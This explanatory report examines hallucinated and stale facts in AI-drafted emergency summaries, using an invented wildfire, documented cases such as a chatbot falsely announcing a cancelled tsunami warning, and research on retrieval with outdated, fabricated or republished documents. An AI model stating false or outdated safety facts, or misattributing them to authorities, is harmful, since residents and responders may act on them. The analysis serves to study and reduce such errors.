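# Catching hallucinated and stale facts in AI-drafted incident information

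## How incident facts reach an AI-drafted summary and go wrong

An AI-drafted incident summary describes a fire, flood, storm or other emergency. A language model (a program that writes by predicting likely next words) drafts it from responders' records, and a person then checks the draft and sends it to officials, other agencies or the public. The model's speed is useful because a large incident produces messages faster than one person can read them.

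An AI-drafted summary can contain hallucinated facts, which none of its sources support, and stale facts, which were true when the source recorded them but are no longer true when someone reads the summary. For example, a closed road may have reopened, or a shelter may have moved. Stale facts are harder to catch in one respect, because a checker who looks for a supporting source will find one.

### From the fire line to the draft

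The natural setting for this kind of drafting is the emergency operations center (EOC), where a government coordinates support, resources and information during an emergency. *Emergency Operations Centers (EOC)*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes the EOC from command at the scene. Commanders at the scene direct the crews, and EOC staff from several agencies support them from off site. An EOC can be a permanent building, a temporary room or a group of people working online, and according to FEMA's *NIMS Emergency Operations Center How-to Quick Reference Guide*, no two have exactly the same design. In all of them, analysts distil a large amount of data from many sources into reports for the people who decide how the jurisdiction will respond, and most of these analysts know the incident only through messages about it.

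The report they produce most regularly is the situation report, a dated, attributed document that states what responders know about an incident at a given time. A glossary in the Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *G 775 Emergency Operations Center Management and Operations Student Manual* (2020) defines it as containing "confirmed or verified information", including the who, what, where and how.

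Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, sorted the contents of 56 humanitarian reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck in 2019, into fifteen types of information. Thirteen cover the disaster and the response to it: casualties, displacement, damage, access constraints, shelter, health, food, water and sanitation, education, funding, coordination, needs in each sector, and response in each sector. The other two are how current the report's data are and where its statements come from. A language model did the first sorting and Kumar approved the result, so the list is one reasonable description of practice and not a standard. It also has no separate type for evacuation zones, which would get much more room in a county's wildfire report than in aid agencies' reports on a cyclone.

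A road closure shows how a fact gets into such a report. A deputy sees flames at the roadside and radios it in. A dispatcher types the message into a log, perhaps some minutes later and in fewer words. Montana Disaster and Emergency Services' *ELG0191 Student Manual* (2025) describes how the Planning Section, which handles information for the command organisation at the scene, collects and evaluates such messages, then passes them on through written plans, briefings, maps and status boards. Under the manual, visiting agencies' representatives also report to their own headquarters on a prearranged schedule, and the incident commander is responsible for authorising what goes to the media. These arrangements are sensible, but they add delay. An hour later the closure may be recorded in the radio log, on the status board, in the EOC's own log, on the county's web page and in the highway department's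 data feed (a stream of records that other computers read automatically). When the road reopens, somebody has to correct every copy, and the corrections will not all happen at the same time.

The language model comes near the end of this path, after the logs, pages and feeds and before the human reviewer. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI technologies that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that emergency data often exist as paper notes, sticky notes or conversations, and that a model cannot use them until someone digitises them. A draft written at 16:30 can therefore omit a hospital's 16:20 phone call simply because nobody has typed it up.

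Many drafting tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and the model writes its answer from them. Software first converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and saves it in a database. When a user asks for a summary, the software converts the request in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's, and ranks them. It then gives the model the request and the top passages, and the model writes the summary.

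Barr and colleagues recommend RAG to emergency managers for tasks that need current information. They argue that it reduces hallucinations and gives the model access to real-time data. The first claim is plausible, because a model that has the road log is less likely to make up a road. The second depends on how the search ranks messages. "Route 9 closed" and "Route 9 reopened" are about equally close in meaning to a question about Route 9, so ranking by closeness doesn't inherently favor the later message. The designers have to add a rule that takes time into account. Even when the model receives both messages, it may base the summary on the older one.

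### An invented fire

The fire in this example is invented, as are its road, zone and agencies. It starts in the early afternoon, and an EOC asks for a draft summary at 16:30.

| Matter | First report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Route 9 | 14:10, closed (deputy, by radio) | 15:40, reopened (highway department's feed) |
| Shelter | 14:30, opens at the school (county web page) | 16:05, moves to the fairgrounds (shelter manager, by phone) |
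| Casualties | 15:00, three injured, "unconfirmed" (fire crew, by radio) | 16:20, two injured and one dead (hospital, by phone) |
| Zone 4 | 14:20, evacuation warning (county alert) | 15:55, evacuation order (county alert) |

A warning here tells residents to get ready to leave, and an order tells them to leave. A correct summary at 16:30 would show Route 9 open, the shelter at the fairgrounds, two people injured and one dead, and Zone 4 under an order.

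Suppose the draft contains the sentence "The fire is 20 per cent contained." This is a hallucinated fact, because no report in the table mentions containment. Situation reports on wildfires usually mention it, so a model with a heading to fill can produce a plausible figure. "Route 9 is closed" is a stale fact, because the deputy's message supports it but a later report on the road in the highway department's feed has superseded that message.

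Other errors are less obvious. "Zone 4 has been under an evacuation order since 14:20" gives the wrong time for a real order. The order came at 15:55, and 14:20 was the time of a different event. An official who reads that sentence at 16:30 will think residents have had more than two hours to leave, when they have had 35 minutes.

"The highway department reports that the shelter has moved to the fairgrounds" gives the right fact with the wrong source. People who follow it will still reach the shelter, but a reviewer who phones the highway department will find no one there who knows about the move, and may delete the true statement and change the location back to the school. Misattribution can also make a weak report seem more authoritative than it is, for instance if the draft credits the crew's radio message to the hospital.

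The fifth error is a dropped hedge. If the EOC had asked for a draft at 15:05, "The fire has injured three people" would have matched the latest report except for the missing word "unconfirmed". The Arkansas Department of Public Safety defines a situation report as containing only confirmed or verified information, so a reader could reasonably mistake a crew's first impression for a verified count. A checklist of contents will probably miss this error. Kumar told the model to record hedged figures and revision language as reporting conventions, but none of the final fifteen types covers hedging because the examples were scattered across groups too small to be included.

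Some definitions of hallucination cover most of these errors. Barr and colleagues apply the word to any response with inaccurate, made-up or nonsense information, which would include the stale road closure. The narrower meaning is more useful for checking. Source attribution, which links each statement to the document or person it came from, exposes the containment figure at once because that figure has no source. By itself, it doesn't catch the stale Route 9 closure. Barr and colleagues liken a good record of origins to the chain of custody for evidence in a court case, but a fact can have a complete record of origins and still be out of date.

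### As-of time, publication time, expiry time

Each fact in the table has an as-of time, when somebody observed or confirmed it. The document containing the fact has a publication time, which can be much later. A fact can also have an expiry time, after which nobody should use it without confirming it again. The as-of and publication times are matters of record, but someone has to set the expiry time by judging how long a road status or a head count stays reliable.

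Suppose a county press officer in the invented fire writes a web update at 15:30. It lists Route 9 as closed, the shelter at the school as open, three people as injured and Zone 4 as under a warning. Every line matches the latest report at that time. But suppose this EOC treats a road status as valid for only thirty minutes after its as-of time. The Route 9 status has an as-of time of 14:10, so it expired at 14:40, fifty minutes before the press officer wrote the update. Approval then delays publication until 16:25. A search tool that puts the newest document first would place this page ahead of the reports of 15:40, 15:55, 16:05 and 16:20, all of which contradict it.

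A fact can be superseded before it expires. If the EOC had set shelter locations to expire after two hours, the school's listing would not have expired until 16:30, although the move superseded it at 16:05. An expired fact may still be true, but nobody has checked it recently. A fact is therefore fit to use if it has not expired and no report with a later as-of time covers the same matter. The test does not use publication time, which is a problem because web pages often display no other time.

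Some agencies already record as-of times for individual facts. Miami County, Ohio's *Incident Essential Elements of Information* form has one "time as of" blank at the top and six more "as of" blanks for fatalities, injuries and missing people, with separate blanks for first responders and civilians. The separate blanks matter when a count is older than the form. With only the time at the top, a 15:00 casualty count in a 16:30 report would be read as a 16:30 count, even though nobody wrote anything false.

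### How facts change, and what a wrong one costs

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic news timelines, some about disasters, in which later updates make an early summary outdated. The updates revise numbers, change an event's place, status or timing, shift responsibility to another party, or reverse the outcome. In one example, about lithium-ion battery fires in Australia, the early summary gives 1,800 incidents and three deaths, and later updates raise those figures to 2,140 and eight. The early summary was a fair account of the information available at the time. Because the timelines are synthetic, they illustrate the kinds of change but cannot show how common each kind is in a real emergency. The invented fire includes a change of place (the shelter), two changes of status (the road and the zone) and a revised number.

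Road closures, shelter details and evacuation zones change at different rates. A road can close, reopen and close again within an hour as the wind turns, and it can be open in one direction only. A shelter's status tends to last longer, but people need to know more than whether it is open, because it can fill up or move without closing. Evacuation zones change when an official decides to change them. In a fast fire, they go from warning to order quickly, and officials downgrade them slowly, often in parts, as crews check power lines and damaged trees. A zone's boundary can also change while its number stays the same.

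Casualty counts are the most deceptive, because people expect them only to rise. A death toll can fall because two agencies counted the same person, examiners found that remains from two places belong to one body, or a coroner ruled that a death had another cause. The number of missing people should fall as they turn up. People also move from one category to another. In the invented fire, the number of injured falls from three to two because one of them has died, though the drop alone looks like good news. A drafting rule that took the highest figure in each category would report three injured and one dead, a total of four people, when the fire has hurt only three.

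The errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a summary lists an open road as closed, drivers take a detour, but if it lists a closed road as open, they may drive into the fire. Wrongly reporting an evacuation order as lifted sends families home to a street that is still in danger, while wrongly reporting it as still in force keeps them away another night. The less harmful errors mostly waste time, and someone can correct them later.

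A little arithmetic shows how far this should tilt a drafter. Let $p$ be the chance that the road is in fact closed, $C_o$ the cost of a wrong "open" and $C_c$ the cost of a wrong "closed". Writing "open" has an expected cost of $pC_o$, and writing "closed" has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_c$. "Open" is the better choice only when

$$p < \frac{C_c}{C_o + C_c}.$$

If wrongly reporting a road as open is fifty times as bad as wrongly reporting it as closed (an illustrative figure), the drafter should write "open" only when the road is at least about 98 per cent likely to be open. An hour-old message seldom justifies that much confidence, which is a reason to give "open" a shorter expiry time than "closed". Often it is more accurate to write "open when last confirmed, at 15:40".

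A wrong "closed" can also do harm. If Route 9 is one of two roads out of Zone 4, leaving it off the list during an evacuation sends everyone onto the other road, and $C_c$ becomes large. The ratio therefore depends on the situation rather than on the word "closed" itself.

### Four wrong sentences with real sources

At 16:30 the EOC's drafting tool produces this:

> As of 16:30, Route 9 is closed. A shelter is open at the school. The fire has injured three people. Zone 4 is under an evacuation warning.

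Every sentence links to the county web update, which does contain all four statements, but all four are wrong. Officials who rely on the draft will plan the evacuation without one of its roads, send families to a school that the shelter has left, and not know that someone has died. Worst, they will believe that people in Zone 4 are still packing under a warning, when those residents should have been on the road since 15:55. The casualty sentence also leaves out the crew's word "unconfirmed", which was in the radio log but not on the web page. The draft opens with "As of 16:30", which is when it was written, but its facts date from 15:30 or earlier.

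This can happen even when the RAG tool works as designed. The tool could not search the highway department's feed. The shelter manager's call was written down in a notebook, and the hospital's was on a sticky note. The evacuation order was in the database, but it was a short alert about one of the four matters in the request, and the county update ranked above it because it touched on all four.

Redrafting the summary every few minutes would not fully solve the problem either. Zou and colleagues observe that rewriting the whole summary after each update can change statements that were already correct and make it hard to see what has changed. Editing the previous report keeps its correct parts, but it also keeps each outdated fact until someone notices it. Neither method would have entered the information on the sticky note into the system.

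A careful reviewer who opens the link will find each statement on an official page that is five minutes old. If she is busy or inclined to trust the machine (automation bias), she may not even open it. An independent check, made from a separate source and without relying on the draft, would reveal the errors. Here that means looking at the highway department's feed and the county's alerts, and phoning the shelter manager and the hospital.

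## Documented errors in real emergencies

Both AI systems and people have made errors like those in the invented fire during real emergencies. The public record is mostly information given to residents, such as chatbot answers, news stories, maps and alerts. It shows which errors occur, who notices them and how hard they are to retract.

### Old facts presented as current

In June 2025, reporters from the news organisation CalMatters tested a chatbot that the California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal Fire) had launched for the public. The chatbot draws its answers from two of the agency's websites, much as a RAG tool in an EOC would draw on the EOC's own records. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* describes how the reporters asked whether crews had contained the Ranch Fire, which had burned 4,293 acres in San Bernardino County. The chatbot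 answered that the fire was 50 per cent contained, based on what it called the "latest" update, dated June 10. That update was six days old, and the fire was 85 per cent contained by the time the reporters asked.

This is a fairly mild case of a stale fact, because understating containment makes people more careful than they need to be, and the answer included its as-of date. The word "latest" was the main problem, because it gave readers a reason not to look further. The Markup counted the answer as outdated rather than incorrect, but that distinction is of little use to someone deciding whether to go home. The chatbot also answered that Cal Fire had no job openings when the state's job site listed two. That error endangers no one, but a claim that nothing exists is hard to check because it has no source to click on.

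Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications told the reporters that a team of about four had tested the chatbot before launch with questions they expected from the public, and that staff were now reviewing real queries to improve the answers. He asked for patience. The Markup's article does not quote him on the Ranch Fire figure. Testing before launch is poorly suited to finding stale facts, because an answer that is correct during the test can be out of date a week later. A live feed of containment figures would be a more direct remedy.

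When monsoon rains flooded Gallup, New Mexico, in July 2026, the news site Prism McKinley County ran a story about a woman drowning in floods, but she had drowned the year before. AI writes and publishes the site's stories without human input, according to Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don't always get in the way*. Gallup's tourism and marketing manager told Source NM, in a report carried by News From The States, that residents believed the recent floods had killed her. City officials said those floods had caused no deaths or injuries, according to the full report on Truthout.

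A woman did drown, but the report gave the wrong time. The fact of her death does not expire, so an expiry time on casualty counts would not catch the error unless the system also knew when she died, which may be hard to recover. A media researcher told Source NM that Prism seemed to base its Gallup stories largely on Facebook posts. *Countering False Information on Social Media in Disasters and Emergencies* (2018), a paper by the Social Media Working Group for Emergency Services and Disaster Management, which advises the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that reposting an old article can automatically give it a new publication date. Nobody has shown that this happened in Gallup, but a tool that sorts by publication date would be vulnerable to it.

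City officials found the error and decided to warn the public. The police department advised residents on Facebook to use verified or official sources. Prism did not respond to Source NM or Straight Arrow News, and neither outlet reports a correction. Prism published an article headlined "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation", but did not identify itself there as the site the officials meant.

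Casualty counts can also go stale within a day or two. During the Texas floods of July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social media site X, gave the death toll as 24 in one post and "43+" in another. The toll later rose to at least 120, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misinformation is already a problem during natural disasters. AI chatbots aren't helping* (2025). Either figure may have matched the news when Grok posted it, but neither post, as the newspaper quotes it, gives an as-of time. The second post also falsely called a screenshot of the first a fabrication, which could confuse readers trying to work out which count was newer.

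### Invented towns and a cancelled warning

On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings around the ocean, including one for Hawaii at 14:43 local time. That evening Grok posted that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 15:23 because data showed no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), reprinted from the San Francisco site SFGATE, reports that the centre actually kept the warning in force until after 22:30 and that the waves did not arrive until later in the evening. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, also describes the false cancellation.

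Of the AI errors described here, Grok's false report of a cancellation could most easily have killed someone. Grok invented the cancellation and wrongly attributed it to the body with the authority to issue one. The exact time and stated reason made the claim look as if a person had checked it. Four minutes later, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Asking a chatbot the same question twice can therefore expose an error, though two matching answers would prove very little. X users spotted the mistake and posted screenshots. Grok replied to one of them, "We'll improve accuracy", and X did not answer SFGATE's request for comment.

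The US National Weather Service (NWS) made a less serious error in January 2026. Its office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map that gave a town called "Orangeotild" a 10 per cent chance of high winds and placed "Whata Bod" outside the area of stronger gusts. Neither town exists. *'Whata Bod'*, a Washington Post story by Mellen, quotes an NWS spokeswoman who said that the office had used AI to create the base map, which "inadvertently displayed illegible city names", and that staff had quickly corrected it. The names were legible enough for readers to notice the error. The forecast was for a Saturday, and the post came down on the Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it.

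The AI system seems to have supplied only the map's background, and nobody in Mellen's account disputes the wind figures. A forecaster could have checked every number against the forecast and still approved the map. Similarly, a reviewer could confirm that the evacuation zones on an incident map were correct and still miss that the streets beneath them were invented.

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager used a chatbot to make a graphic of where the storm might bring a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, to the Alabama coast. The manager published the graphic, which was inaccurate. Grist heard about it from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, and she heard about it from a meteorologist who noticed the error, so this second-hand account deserves some caution. Grist does not specify what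 was wrong with the graphic, so the error was probably a hallucinated fact, but this is not certain. Grist also does not mention a correction.

Myers explained that the manager wanted local officials to focus on the risk to the county, and that the AI "did what he wanted it to do". Users have little reason to doubt a draft that supports the point they are trying to make. It took a meteorologist to see the problem, which suggests that a second reviewer with the same training as the first might have missed it too.

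### The same errors without AI

People were repeating old shelter lists long before chatbots. In January 2026, social media users in Floyd County, Georgia, shared a list of churches and recreation centres that had served as warming centres several years earlier. The Georgia Sun reported that only the Salvation Army was open. The county's emergency management agency warned residents about the list on the Friday, a day before forecasters expected freezing rain to begin. Similarly, after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, a Facebook appeal for a village reached about 350,000 people within 48 hours, but the Social Media Working Group found that the village had already received the help it needed.

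A false story can also come from a source. During the Texas floods, a local editor published five paragraphs about the rescue of two girls from a tree, which he credited to unnamed "witnesses" and "sources on the ground". PolitiFact reports that he had not asked officials first because he expected them to confirm nothing before a press conference. A few hours later the Kerr County sheriff told him the story was untrue, and he retracted it. The story was not strictly a hallucination, because people had told him it was true. The sheriff's independent information exposed the error, which source attribution would not have caught.

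The best-known human case has been slightly distorted in retelling. In 2017, erosion at the Oroville Dam in California led officials to order nearby and downstream communities to evacuate. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* cites a Homeland Security study as finding that an inaccurate map caused "an unnecessary mass evacuation". The Social Media Working Group's report, apparently the study in question, differs on both the map and its effect. The NWS had posted a map of where it expected flooding from rain, which covered all of Sacramento County. Just after 18:00, another social media account reposted the map with news of the evacuation, and readers mistook the flood area for the evacuation area. The working group describes a surge of 911 calls but no needless evacuation. Nextgov's *Can first responders counter fake news?* (2018) also mentions only unnecessary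 911 calls.

The Oroville rumour started when someone put a map of one thing next to news of another, which didn't require getting any fact wrong. An AI draft could easily do the same with two documents about the same county. Grist's sentence seems to be an example of a person giving a wrong source.

Kerr County's list of missing people is harder to classify. Officials first counted 161 people as missing, then 97, and on Saturday 19 July 2025 they announced that three were still missing, according to KSAT's *Missing persons count in Kerr County drops from 97 to 3* (2025). Fortune's *3 people are still missing from deadly July 4 floods in Texas* (2025), an Associated Press story, gives the same sequence in rounder numbers, and The Texas Tribune's *Number missing from Hill Country floods down to 3* (2025) gives an estimate of 101 as late as Monday of that week. The city of Kerrville said agencies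 had followed up the reports and found many of the people safe.

Each count may have been a fair record of the reports officials had at the time. But "missing" meant "reported missing", and if a summary omits "reported", readers could mistake 161 open enquiries for 161 people lost in a flood. An EOC that planned its search teams around the higher figure could have kept crews looking for people who were at home.

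With one addition to the third type, the five error types from the invented fire cover most of these cases:

| Error | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated fact | Idaho towns; tsunami cancellation; probably the hurricane graphic | None clear |
| Stale fact | Ranch Fire containment; Texas death tolls, once the count rose | Floyd County warming centres; Nepal appeal |
| Wrong time or wrong event | Gallup drowning | Oroville flood map |
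| Wrong source | Cancellation credited to the tsunami centre | Evacuation finding credited to Homeland Security |
| Dropped hedge | None clear | "Missing" for "reported missing" in Kerr County |

The last row probably has no AI case mainly because outsiders can't easily spot this kind of error. Readers can look up a town on a map, but they can't tell that a draft has lost the word "unconfirmed" unless they have seen the original message. The first row has no human case, but people do make things up in disasters. The working group's paper has several examples, including a Twitter user who claimed during Hurricane Sandy that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded.

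AI can also fix problems in what people write. Grist asked for a test of software from EM1, a startup that makes AI tools for emergency managers, on a real flood alert from a New Mexico county. The alert told people to evacuate but didn't name the sender or the place. The software's version named the county and left marked blanks for the flood's location and the evacuation area, which is much better than guessing them. However, the original listed McGee Park as open for "people and pets, RV", and the new version mentioned only people and pets, leaving out a detail that anyone evacuating in a motorhome would have wanted.

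### What a correction costs

On 9 August 2026, Summit County, Utah, meant to send an evacuation order for the Rocky Canyon Fire to 107 people near the town of Henefer, but phones from Evanston, Wyoming, to Salt Lake City received it. Staff had drafted a message with specific information about the fire, but residents saw only an instruction to evacuate, according to KPCW's *Summit County details accidental fire evacuation alert* (2026).

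Summit County's own review, released in November, blamed both people and software for the misfired evacuation alert (Thomas, 2026, *Summit County says human mistakes, software issues contributed to misfired evacuation alert*). KPCW's *El condado de Summit afirma que errores humanos y fallos de software* (2026), the Spanish version of that story, gives the details. An employee drew a circle on a map, and the software counted 107 subscribers inside it. The circle somehow disappeared before the employee pressed "send", but the count on the screen did not change. The software also displayed the parts of the message in a different order than residents' phones did. Neither fault explains how the alert reached Wyoming. The county suspects that distant cell towers had been carrying its identification codes.

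The 107 on the screen was stale because it described a circle that no longer existed. An employee who checked it before sending would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who approves an AI draft could have the same problem if the text or recipient list changes after the preview.

Summit County then chose not to send a correction through the same system. Its spokesperson explained in KPCW's *Widespread evacuation alarm causes confusion in Wasatch Back* that people who did need to leave might receive both messages and think the order no longer applied to them. The county also did not know why the first alert had spread so far, so it could not be sure where a second would go. It instead notified dispatchers, the media and leaders in every Utah county.

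This choice also had drawbacks. One resident told KPCW that she knew several Park City families who had left home, and that Spanish-speaking residents never got a notice in Spanish that the alert was false. Still, the county's reasoning holds up, because a mistaken all-clear could have killed some of the 107, while silence on the alert system left thousands of others frightened for an afternoon. A correction that named Henefer might have served both groups, but staff had written a specific message the first time too, and the phones had not displayed it.

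Corrections also take up officials' time. Gallup's officials decided to warn the public about Prism during a meeting that was otherwise about the floods and a broken water main. At Oroville, a Twitter user was correcting the map at 18:30, but people kept calling 911 about Oroville until Sacramento County's EOC staff recorded live videos at 20:50 and broadcasters picked them up. Deleting a post is quicker, but it doesn't correct the information for people who have already read it.

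An internal summary is easier for an EOC to correct, because the EOC knows who received it and can phone them. But a correction can still cause the confusion that Summit County feared. For example, a notice to disregard the 16:30 summary also withdraws its correct lines, and a reader may think an evacuation order has ended. The EOC can avoid this by naming the wrong line and giving the new fact with its as-of time.

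### What case reports leave out

None of these cases involves an AI-drafted internal summary that misled responders in an EOC, and the news stories and official documents describing them don't mention one. Such a case could have gone unreported, since internal summaries rarely become public and the staff who use AI may not admit it. Experts told Grist that official adoption is low but that many emergency managers already write messages with chatbots, some through personal or free accounts. If one of those drafts misled the staff on a shift, the EOC might record it as an ordinary error by the sender.

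Even a long list of incidents would not give an error rate, because nobody counts the drafts that were right. Errors that reviewers catch before release are missing too. Suppose an office produces $N$ drafts, a share $e$ of them contain an error, reviewers catch a share $c$ of those, and outsiders notice and report a share $r$ of the rest. The number of public cases is then

$$N \times e \times (1-c) \times r.$$

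An EOC cannot tell from public cases alone whether its checking works. Suppose two offices each produce 1,000 drafts, and outsiders report every error that gets out. In the first office, 200 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 198 of them. In the second, two drafts are wrong and reviewers catch neither. Both offices end up with two public cases, although the first has a much less accurate drafting tool and much better reviewers.

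Outsiders are also more likely to report some kinds of error than others. "Whata Bod" is funny and obviously wrong, whereas 50 per cent containment looks normal until someone compares it with the current figure. Stale facts therefore probably make up a larger share of errors than of news reports. Reporters may also be more interested in a mistake when AI made it, so the table's counts of AI and human cases don't show which is more reliable.

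An audit with a fixed set of questions can give a failure rate, because the auditor knows how many answers there were. The Los Angeles Times cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that 40 per cent of responses from 11 AI tools in June 2025 contained false information or failed to answer. This figure combines false answers with non-answers, though someone who isn't given a shelter's location can phone to ask for it, while a family given the wrong location may go to a building that is closed.

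## Tests of how language models handle superseded documents

Unlike news reports, controlled tests can measure how often a model repeats a superseded fact. Several teams have given language models old and new documents about the same fact and counted how often the models answered from the old one. Sources also often conflict on topics other than emergencies. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25 per cent of unambiguous factual questions turn up conflicting evidence on Google.

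### Where a stale fact can enter

Suppose an analyst in the invented fire asks at 16:30 whether Route 9 is open. If the model writes its own search query and includes an outdated time, as in "Route 9 closure 14:00", the search may return the deputy's message and miss the reopening. A sensible query can still fail if the search ranks the old message first, and a model that receives both messages can still answer from the old one.

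Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, call these pre-retrieval, retrieval and post-retrieval failures. They divide post-retrieval failures into distraction, where other documents lead the model away from an answer it can otherwise get right, and interpretation, where it fails even when given only the right document, perhaps because it misreads a table. The distinction matters when repairing a tool, because a better search engine won't help a model that already has the highway department's message and still writes "closed".

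The TREK test suite finds the faulty stage by running each failed question again. It compares the addresses of the pages the search returned with those of the pages that hold the answer. If they don't match, a second language model looks for the same information elsewhere in the results. If the information is missing, that model judges whether the queries were reasonable. Reasonable queries point to a retrieval failure and poor ones to a pre-retrieval failure.

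TREK then gives the original model only the right pages. If the model answers incorrectly, TREK labels the failure as interpretation. If it answers correctly, TREK adds back everything the original search returned, and if the model now fails, TREK labels the failure as distraction. Two human reviewers checked 94 failures and nearly always agreed with TREK's labels.

The last rerun includes the right pages even if the original search missed them. One failure can therefore count as both retrieval and distraction. "Distraction" means the model would have failed even with the right page, whether or not it had that page the first time.

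### Failures after a successful search

TREK's 144 questions, all about facts that change quickly, come from three earlier collections: 49 from FreshQA, 31 from InfoDeepSeek and 64 from SealQA. Of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues compared, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1 per cent correctly with web search and 48.6 per cent without it. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro came second with 64.6 per cent.

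The researchers then traced these two models' failures. For GPT-5.4, 88.9 per cent involved a post-retrieval failure and 27.8 per cent involved a pre-retrieval or retrieval failure. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the shares were 100 and 23.1 per cent. Both models failed mainly in reasoning after retrieval, and distraction accounted for most of those failures.

That finding depends on a very good search engine. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1 per cent with OpenAI's search tool, but between 36.1 and 43.1 per cent with DuckDuckGo, Tavily or Claude's web search, which is worse than with no search. An EOC's search over its logs is unlikely to match OpenAI's search over the web, so search may cause a larger share of its failures than TREK's figures suggest. The result also depends on the questions. SealQA revised each of its questions until leading models consistently failed it, and GPT-5.4 answered 54.7 per cent of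 them correctly, compared with 85.7 per cent of FreshQA's.

Hu and colleagues also found errors in the reference answers, and 86 per cent of these arose because the facts or the source pages had changed after the answers were written. If an EOC tested its own tool during a fire, its answer key could be out of date within an hour.

### Which documents mislead a model

To find out which documents cause errors, Hu and colleagues gave the models the right pages and up to 20 others for each question, and did not let them search for more. The instructions told the models to put conflicting values in date order and ignore any that a later document had superseded. In some runs, the models first selected the documents they judged relevant, current and reliable, then answered using only those. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

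| Added documents | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, filtered | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | – | 70.1 | – |
| Outdated | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| Outdated, off-target and adversarial | 43.1 | 57.6 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by about six points. Off-target pages lowered scores more. These pages answer a slightly different question, such as who holds the United States record when the question is about the world record. The researchers favored off-target pages newer than the right one, so that picking the newest document would often give a wrong answer. In an incident, an off-target page could be a new report on Route 9 in the next county or on Zone 4 of another fire. Neither the number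 of outdated documents nor the position of the right page made a significant difference in separate runs with GPT-5.4-mini.

The adversarial documents were either fabrications, which were passages from the right page with a wrong answer edited in, or republications, which were old pages with a new date and unchanged claims. Republication matters more for emergencies because it can happen without bad intent. In the invented fire, for example, the county's 16:25 web update included a 14:10 road closure. The study did not test the two kinds separately, so how much each contributed to the fall is unknown. Its false documents also had made-up site names that strongly suggested they were fake, whereas a stale county page has the county's real address. The runs with hidden addresses are closer to that situation, although an EOC should rarely encounter so many fabrications.

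The models relied heavily on timestamps and source domains. When Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the source domains of correct and adversarial pages lowered it by 23.6 points. They consider it a weakness that the models judge documents by surface signals instead of content. That criticism is only partly fair for incident reports. If one message reads "Route 9 open" and another "Route 9 closed", only their times show which is current, and a model should use them. But a wrong timestamp is then likely to cause an error in the draft.

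With adversarial documents and visible addresses, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 14.5 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 15.9, but with outdated and off-target pages it lowered each score by about three points. A third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, gained just over four points from filtering in both settings without adversarial documents. The paper prints two contradictory sets of adversarial results for this model, one showing a heavy loss and the other a gain, so neither is usable. For an EOC whose main problem is old messages rather than forged ones, the relevant results are those with outdated pages only. In that setting, the effect of filtering ranged from a two-point loss to a four-point gain, which hardly justifies an extra step.

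### One outdated document against a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often a model that already answers a question correctly switches to a wrong answer when given an outdated document. Its dataset contains 317 reversals, in which an official source once supported one answer and a later source supports another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. The US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies is a reversal of this kind.

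Let $E_m$ be the set of questions that model $m$ answers correctly without any document. For question $q_i$, let $d_i$ be the outdated document, $y_i^*$ the current answer, and $\hat{y}_m(q_i,d_i)$ the answer the model gives once it has the document. The poisoning rate is

$$P_m = \frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i \in E_m} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_m(q_i,d_i) \neq y_i^*\right].$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $P_m$ is the share of initially right answers that become wrong when the model is given the document.

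On the medical reversals with a neutral prompt, the document turned 19 of Qwen2.5-7B's 51 right answers wrong (37 per cent) and 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 53 (30 per cent). When Ahmed and colleagues told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75 and 66 per cent. Calling the document "most current" made no detectable difference with that instruction, but without it the label raised Qwen's rate from 37 to 61 per cent.

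It makes sense to instruct a drafting tool to follow its source documents, because this discourages the model from filling gaps with invented facts, such as a false containment figure. But the same instruction also makes the tool more likely to repeat outdated facts from those documents, such as an old road closure.

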